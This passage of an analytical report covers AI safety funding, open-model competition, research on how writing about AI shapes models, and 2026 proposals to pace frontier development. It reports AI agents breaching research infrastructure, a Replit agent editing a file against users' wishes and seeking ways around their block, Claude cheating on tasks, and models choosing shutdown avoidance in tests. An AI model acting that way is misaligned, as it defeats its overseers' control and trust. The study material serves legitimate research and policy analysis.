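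These figures are small for the size of the problem that safety advocates describe. By early 2026, companies were spending $650 billion a year on AI equipment, or about $40 million every half hour. The head count is also rough because, as with membranes, it includes relabelled work. It is hard to say whether someone at a laboratory who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is working on safety or on the product.

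Laboratories have made safety promises that outsiders could not enforce. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find a way, within four years, to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told reporters that it had never received that share. Nobody outside OpenAI could demand milestones, the way officials can when they fund a membrane programme.

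A security failure had more effect on OpenAI's research. On 20 July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it used most of the computing power that still went to its new Astra class of models to test security improvements. In August it restricted Astra further because of the model's possible hacking ability. The class's share of computing then fell by 59% in a week, but the restriction mostly moved research instead of reducing it, since other models took up about 85% of the share that Astra lost.

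Critics say that AI safety, a small field with generous donors, drew attention, students and influence away from research on bias, surveillance and labour. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe how online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions helped unite a community around the risk of catastrophe. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and to concern for the very long-term future.

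It is hard to show that work on extinction risk has displaced research on present harms such as bias. Donors who fear extinction would probably not have paid for studies of biased hiring software instead, so the field may have brought in more money than it diverted. Displacement of attention is more plausible, because attention is scarcer than money. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That supports the critics to some extent, though the government was also moving away from the word "safety". The American institute also dropped the word a few months later, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the technical work at both institutes continued, which is easier under an umbrella term because people can change the label and keep the research.

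### What outsiders can study

Outside researchers need a model's weights for many experiments, and for some they also need its training data. Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, studied how the frequency of names in training text affects which facts a model gets right. The study used Olmo because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes everything. Yuan He describes the work in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

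A company that releases a good open-weight model influences what thousands of outside researchers study, whether or not it means to. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in August 2025, gives the example of reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. This was the most exciting area of research at the time, and outside researchers did most of their work on it with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was strong at mathematics and code. If a quirk of Qwen affects the results, researchers may mistake it for a property of language models in general.

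In the text that launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, Nathan Lambert, who then worked at Ai2, argued that American models had led in 2024 but that at least five laboratories in China now had open models as good as or better than the best American one. To catch up, he wrote, the United States needed at least one laboratory that trained open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. A later version on the project's own site raises this to several laboratories. Its signatories include the head of Hugging Face, a research director at Nvidia and professors at Stanford and Berkeley.

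Lambert and Brand (2026) say they designed the data in *The ATOM Report* to "inspire more precise investment". They report that by March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. In February, 69% of new adapted models were built on Qwen and 11% on Meta's Llama, whose share had peaked at 44% in August 2024.

The figures overstate how far the United States had fallen behind. Downloads include every request for a model's files, even those from automated tests and bots, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did 17 to 20 times better than Lambert and Brand's benchmark for their size. Still, traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, shows a similar trend. Chinese companies' share of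 the open-model text it handled rose from under 3% to more than 70% in 14 months.

Much of what ATOM asked for has since happened:

- Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for fully open models, and its new computers came into use in May 2026.
- Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*.
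- Reflection, a New York company valued at $25 billion, signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion and released its first model, Beam, in October 2026.
- Amazon has released an open model called Ergo, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, discuss.

ATOM deserves little credit for the first of these. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* dates the award to August 2025, the month ATOM began, and the NSF takes far longer than a month to consider a proposal. Two DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in March 2024, more than a year earlier. Nvidia has commercial reasons for its spending, because its open models keep developers tied to its hardware, as The Decoder notes. DeepSeek had also alarmed American investors and officials months before Lambert first wrote about ATOM.

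The project probably did more to coordinate people than to persuade them. It gave a name, a chip count and a chart to companies and officials who were already worried. The open letter that Microsoft and others signed in July 2026 made a similar case. Lambert, who left Ai2 in 2026, makes a stronger claim for this sort of work in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, writing that when somebody publishes a feasible plan, "the world bends towards that plan". But a plan is also more likely to look feasible when events are already heading in that direction.

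The money has not restored the lead. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that in Reflection AI's own tests, Beam scored about as well as a Chinese model from July that already had a successor. The four developers with the most-used open models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and Nvidia was fifth.

### Models that read predictions about themselves

Language models learn from collections of text that include novels about murderous computers, news about AI and safety researchers' own warnings. If a model learns from this text that AI systems deceive people, it may be more likely to deceive people when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Unlike the other prophecies discussed so far in this report, this one doesn't require anyone to believe it, because the text affects the model directly.

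Researchers can test how writing about AI affects the models trained on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The first version learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with about 9% of the data removed, including most text about AI and text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one version's documents the systems misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well.

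They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios kept back |
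|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI did lead the models to make worse choices. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which did not extend to the held-out scenarios. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which did extend to them. It also worked better than removing text, perhaps because many of the good examples described an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training text contained almost no examples of an AI making a serious choice.

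Before releasing models, developers train them further on conversations and on people's preferences, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although those documents had initially made it worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

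The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world, and they were far smaller than current frontier models. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition. The models with good examples also scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

After readers complained that its stories might teach AI systems to misbehave, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that later training matters much more than what a model has read. Claude, for example, behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the robots of science fiction. The group expects the main danger to come from training on hard problems, which rewards a model for succeeding whatever the obstacles. It cites an agent at the coding company Replit that edited a file after its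 users told it not to, then looked for ways around the block they put in place.

It also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents. Claude cheated more often on a tempting task if the documents described Claude as cheating often, but ordinary later training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' result for bad examples agrees with this, but their result for good examples does not, because a 25-point difference after identical later training is too large to call a minor influence. However, they did not use the kind of training the AI Futures Project considers most important, so the strongest part of its argument remains untested.

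The group's practical point that one more story adds very little to the training data holds up well. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial text. A 50,000-token scenario is less than a hundred-thousandth of that, although a famous one also adds text when people quote and discuss it. If the effect proved serious, the group would want developers to clean their training data, since nobody could stop people from discussing dangerous AI.

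Developers have made a few attempts to control what their models learn from writing about AI. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had absorbed details from published transcripts of the company's experiments on deceptive AI, and that the company had corrected the problem before release. Some researchers now put a unique string of characters in such material so that developers can find it and exclude it from training. There is little public evidence that companies filter out general predictions about AI, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding examples of well-behaved AI would work better. Some of their examples came from a group called Hyperstition, which had collected hundreds of thousands of such stories.

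Researchers seem to have kept publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues released their artificial documents, including those about misbehaving AI, and based one of their test scenarios on a passage in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also continued to write scenarios, though it said it was working on one where AI systems are especially well aligned and everything goes well.

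## Attempts to steer development through expectations

Some people who publish statements about AI's future say openly that they hope to change it. In 2026 they took four approaches: promising to slow down if competitors did the same, proposing a ban, describing a future worth aiming for, and setting out several possible futures or dated forecasts that readers could check later.

### Slowing down if the others do

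On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324 for 2 August. Almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

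The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The signatories explained that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. This is why a laboratory might make a conditional commitment, promising to slow down if the others do too.

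Suppose a laboratory gains 2 if all laboratories slow down and loses 5 if it slows alone, compared with carrying on as before. If it thinks the others will slow down with probability p, slowing is worth 2p − 5(1 − p), or 7p − 5, so it should slow only if p is above five-sevenths, about 71%. If it has four competitors who decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to slow down for p to reach that level.

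Campaigners can persuade the laboratory that AI is more dangerous than it thought, which raises the gain from a joint slowdown. Inspectors can do more, because they give the laboratory better grounds for trusting competitors who comply. They also reduce its loss if one of them cheats, since the laboratory finds out early and can return to full speed.

| Situation | Gain if all slow | Loss if it slows alone | Lowest p at which slowing pays |
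|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Persuasion raises the gain | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| Inspection cuts the loss | 2 | 1 | 33% |

To bring the threshold down to 33% by persuasion alone, campaigners would have to raise the gain from 2 to 10.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company first give outside evaluators such as METR the sort of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back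 their products.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But eleven weeks after the essay, Congress had passed no new law.

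*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a plan on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks, accept audits and embedded evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next. The government could block training or release. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

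David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while businesses with many small custom models cannot. This concern is fair for audits if a law applied them to everyone, but much weaker for a waiting period on models that advance the frontier, since companies that adapt small models do not train frontier models. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks had told Amodei in September that the laboratories needed nobody's permission to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Neither response addresses the loss of 5 that a laboratory expects if it slows alone.

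Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could benefit the leading company. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection because he asks for a law that would also bind Anthropic, though he would still have helped design it.

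Anthropic's promises show how hard it is to make a commitment that does not depend on competitors. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The reversal gives competitors less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaigning organisation, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

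Anthropic slowed down a little that autumn. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next models from November to January, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The delay to January is weaker evidence of restraint, because Anthropic benefited from it whatever its competitors did. Staff used the time to improve security, and the company reported fixing more than 18,000 security problems.

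Amodei also hopes to influence competitors by example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. The larger difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that a company sets a more powerful example when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

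All these proposals are vague about what laboratories would have to do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want and supporters claim benefits it would not bring. This matters especially for the conditional promise, because if two laboratories promise to pace themselves but mean different things, each may later think the other has cheated.

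### A ban as a focal point

The waiting period could be 14, 60 or 90 days, with no obvious reason to choose any of them. Officials had the same trouble with the June executive order, when they cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A ban avoids this bargaining. Schelling made this argument about poison gas in the Second World War. Enemies could settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can likewise argue that a ban is easier to agree on than a speed of development.

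Opponents of superintelligence have sought a ban through public appeals and legislation. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures within days. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, but Sanders was still urging a pause and a ban in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

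Breaches of a ban on superintelligence are harder to identify than the use of gas in war, because nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent. A bill therefore has to list warning signs, which are as open to dispute as a speed. In November 2026, the magazine Reason claimed in a headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That line is also blurred, since agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do part of the research on their successors. Legislators would again have to choose a number, this time for how much of that research AI may do.

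Poison gas is also an imperfect precedent. The main European powers mostly kept to the rule on the battlefield. The rule's clarity probably helped, but they also held stocks of gas and feared retaliation. AI developers have less to fear from a competitor who breaks a rule in retaliation, and more to lose if the competitor breaks it first. Amodei rejects a halt partly for this reason, since he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI instead.

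### A plan instead of a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published "Plan A", a year-by-year account of the best course its members could devise for the United States up to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, calls it "a wish list" rather than a prediction. In the plan, American leaders make only good choices, while other governments behave as the project thinks they would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that suits them.

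The plan depends on a deal with China that both sides can verify. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips and use sales records and other evidence to find existing ones, about 98.5% of them by the project's estimate. They move these chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause when AI is about as capable as the best human minds, and use it to work on alignment before anyone builds anything stronger.

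The project hopes that voters and officials will use the plan as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome. Astral Codex Ten also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. A detailed account of inspections could also support the conditional promise by giving each side reason to think that the other could not easily cheat.

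Although the text is called a plan, it contains forecasts. The project predicts that China would accept the deal, partly because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. It also predicts that inspectors could find nearly all the chips and that engineers could have the monitoring technology ready within a year or two. A reader may share the goal and still doubt all of these predictions. The least supported assumption is that an American president will be wise, and the project does not argue that this is likely.

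Readers may not distinguish between the two kinds of text. Investors seem to have sold shares because of Citrini's memo, and some readers judged the happier ending of *AI 2027* as a recommendation, despite the disclaimers in both. Astral Codex Ten introduces "Plan A" by recalling the "eerie accuracy" of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, which encourages readers to trust the plan because of his forecasting record. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same text, labelled as a forecast for half of them and as a plan for the rest, and asking how likely they think its events are.

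Kokotajlo separates what he wants from what he expects. He had published rough odds for several broad courses that governments might take, and he later became more optimistic, largely because of the letter "Pacing the Frontier". His revision is evidence that an attempt to steer AI development can change an expert's expectations, but he already wanted a slowdown and was watching for signs of one.

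### Several futures, and forecasts that people can check

A single vivid scenario can lead people to prepare only for that future. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or many compete. Policymakers are meant to test a policy against all of them and keep what works in most. For example, a rule based on training computation works only if the most dangerous models are also the largest, whereas a duty to report serious incidents is useful either way.

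The scenario called "Plateau" can already be compared with events. In it, the largest public models of mid-2026 use well over 10^27 training operations, but progress flattens because developers run short of good data. Roughly the reverse happened. Models proved famous theorems, although few were known to have used more than 10^26 operations. In one ending of "Plateau", governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that American legislators chose. Scenarios meant to be diverse can therefore still share an assumption about training compute with the officials who are supposed to learn from them.

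The think tank never claimed that "Plateau" would happen, so this mismatch does not prove it wrong. But the method's weakness is that its futures range from stagnation to an intelligence explosion, so the set can hardly be wrong, and an official can pick the one that supports what the ministry already wanted.

Forecasts that give dates and numbers can be checked later. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for two and a half years after publication would take nearly four years to arrive. The forecasters graded their own work, as OpenAI did with its research intern, but anyone can repeat the exercise with the same published numbers. The grades help readers decide how far to trust the forecaster next time, but they don't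 show that the forecast steered development.

There is little evidence that older attempts to use foresight changed technologies. Shell's planners described a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973, and admirers often credit them with preparing the company for it. Pierre Wack, who led the work, later wrote that the first scenarios had done little to help managers make decisions. Although well made, the scenarios had not by themselves changed what managers took for granted, so the planners then had to work on those assumptions.

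Constructive technology assessment, which Arie Rip and other Dutch researchers developed from the 1980s, brings users, critics and regulators into the design of a technology while it is still easy to change. Anticipatory governance, which American scholars of nanotechnology promoted in the 2000s, combines foresight with public discussion and puts social scientists into laboratories. Amodei's embedded evaluators would also work alongside researchers, but mainly to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, whereas the social scientists wanted researchers to reconsider what they were making.

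A small British project is one of the clearer cases of foresight changing an outcome. In 2011 researchers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up, as a step towards reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. Their funder required a review of the project's wider implications and then postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it in 2012. A dispute about a patent application also contributed to the cancellation, and other scientists went on studying the technique. The review probably worked as well as it did because the funder could withhold permission. Nobody has that power over a frontier AI laboratory that pays for its own research, but Amodei's proposed law would change that.

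### Who speaks and who listens

People with money and attention have an advantage in all four approaches. Critics and academics had called for a slowdown for years, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a turning point when the laboratories' own founders and chief scientists took up the idea. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The companies were thus helping decide what a reasonable slowdown would look like before outsiders had negotiated with them.

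Better evidence may also explain the change. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. By the time of the letter, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

Attention has not given AI executives much control over Washington. By October, lawmakers and White House officials had begun to see them as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Much of what the executives now ask for is popular, but their proposals might fare better if they came from someone else.

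Messages written for one audience also reach others. Amodei assured Americans that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice their country's lead, and he wants export controls on chips to continue. To Beijing, the same assurance means that China would stay behind. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". "Plan A" offers China a tie, which should be easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington. Despite China's hostility to pacing, the US and Chinese governments took steps in September towards a hotline for AI incidents.

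Anthropic had sold shares to the public in November at $83, and the price had dipped below that the week before Amodei announced the delay. On the morning of the announcement, the shares were up about 8%. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what caused the rise, but the news evidently did not start a panic among investors.

### Choosing a forecast for its effects

Forecasters always choose which possibilities to describe, and they can honestly choose one because people ought to prepare for it, but it is dishonest to state a probability they do not believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but says ten to get a law passed. Legislators who weigh the delay against lives that AI might save would then overestimate its benefit tenfold, and they could not correct the mistake because they would not know that the forecaster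 chose the number for its effect.

Self-fulfilling predictions are less simple. In the example of ten firms, "all ten will invest" and "none will invest" would each come true if the firms believed it. A forecaster who publishes the first misleads the firms, without lying, by presenting it as a fact about the technology. It would be more honest to say that the investment will pay off if at least six firms make it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". These two objections need separate support, because the harm a belief does is a reason to take care in voicing it but is not evidence that it is false.

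One way to judge such a statement is to ask whether it would still work if its audience knew why the author had chosen it. Schelling's department store sign would still work, because customers who know it exists only to bring them together will still go to the information booth. An inflated probability would lose its effect once readers knew why it had been inflated. "Plan A" does fairly well on this test, since its authors present it as something they want. According to Astral Codex Ten, they moved their ideas about dividing up the galaxies from the main text to a public epilogue for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

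"Pacing the Frontier" is a more doubtful case. Nate Soares of MIRI suspects that ordinary readers take its phrase "address emerging risks" to mean the security failures of that summer, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks this was right because it let people with different fears sign the same text. Most coalitions work this way, but a senator who backs the letter as a response to hacking may reasonably trust the next letter less after learning that some signatories were thinking of extinction.
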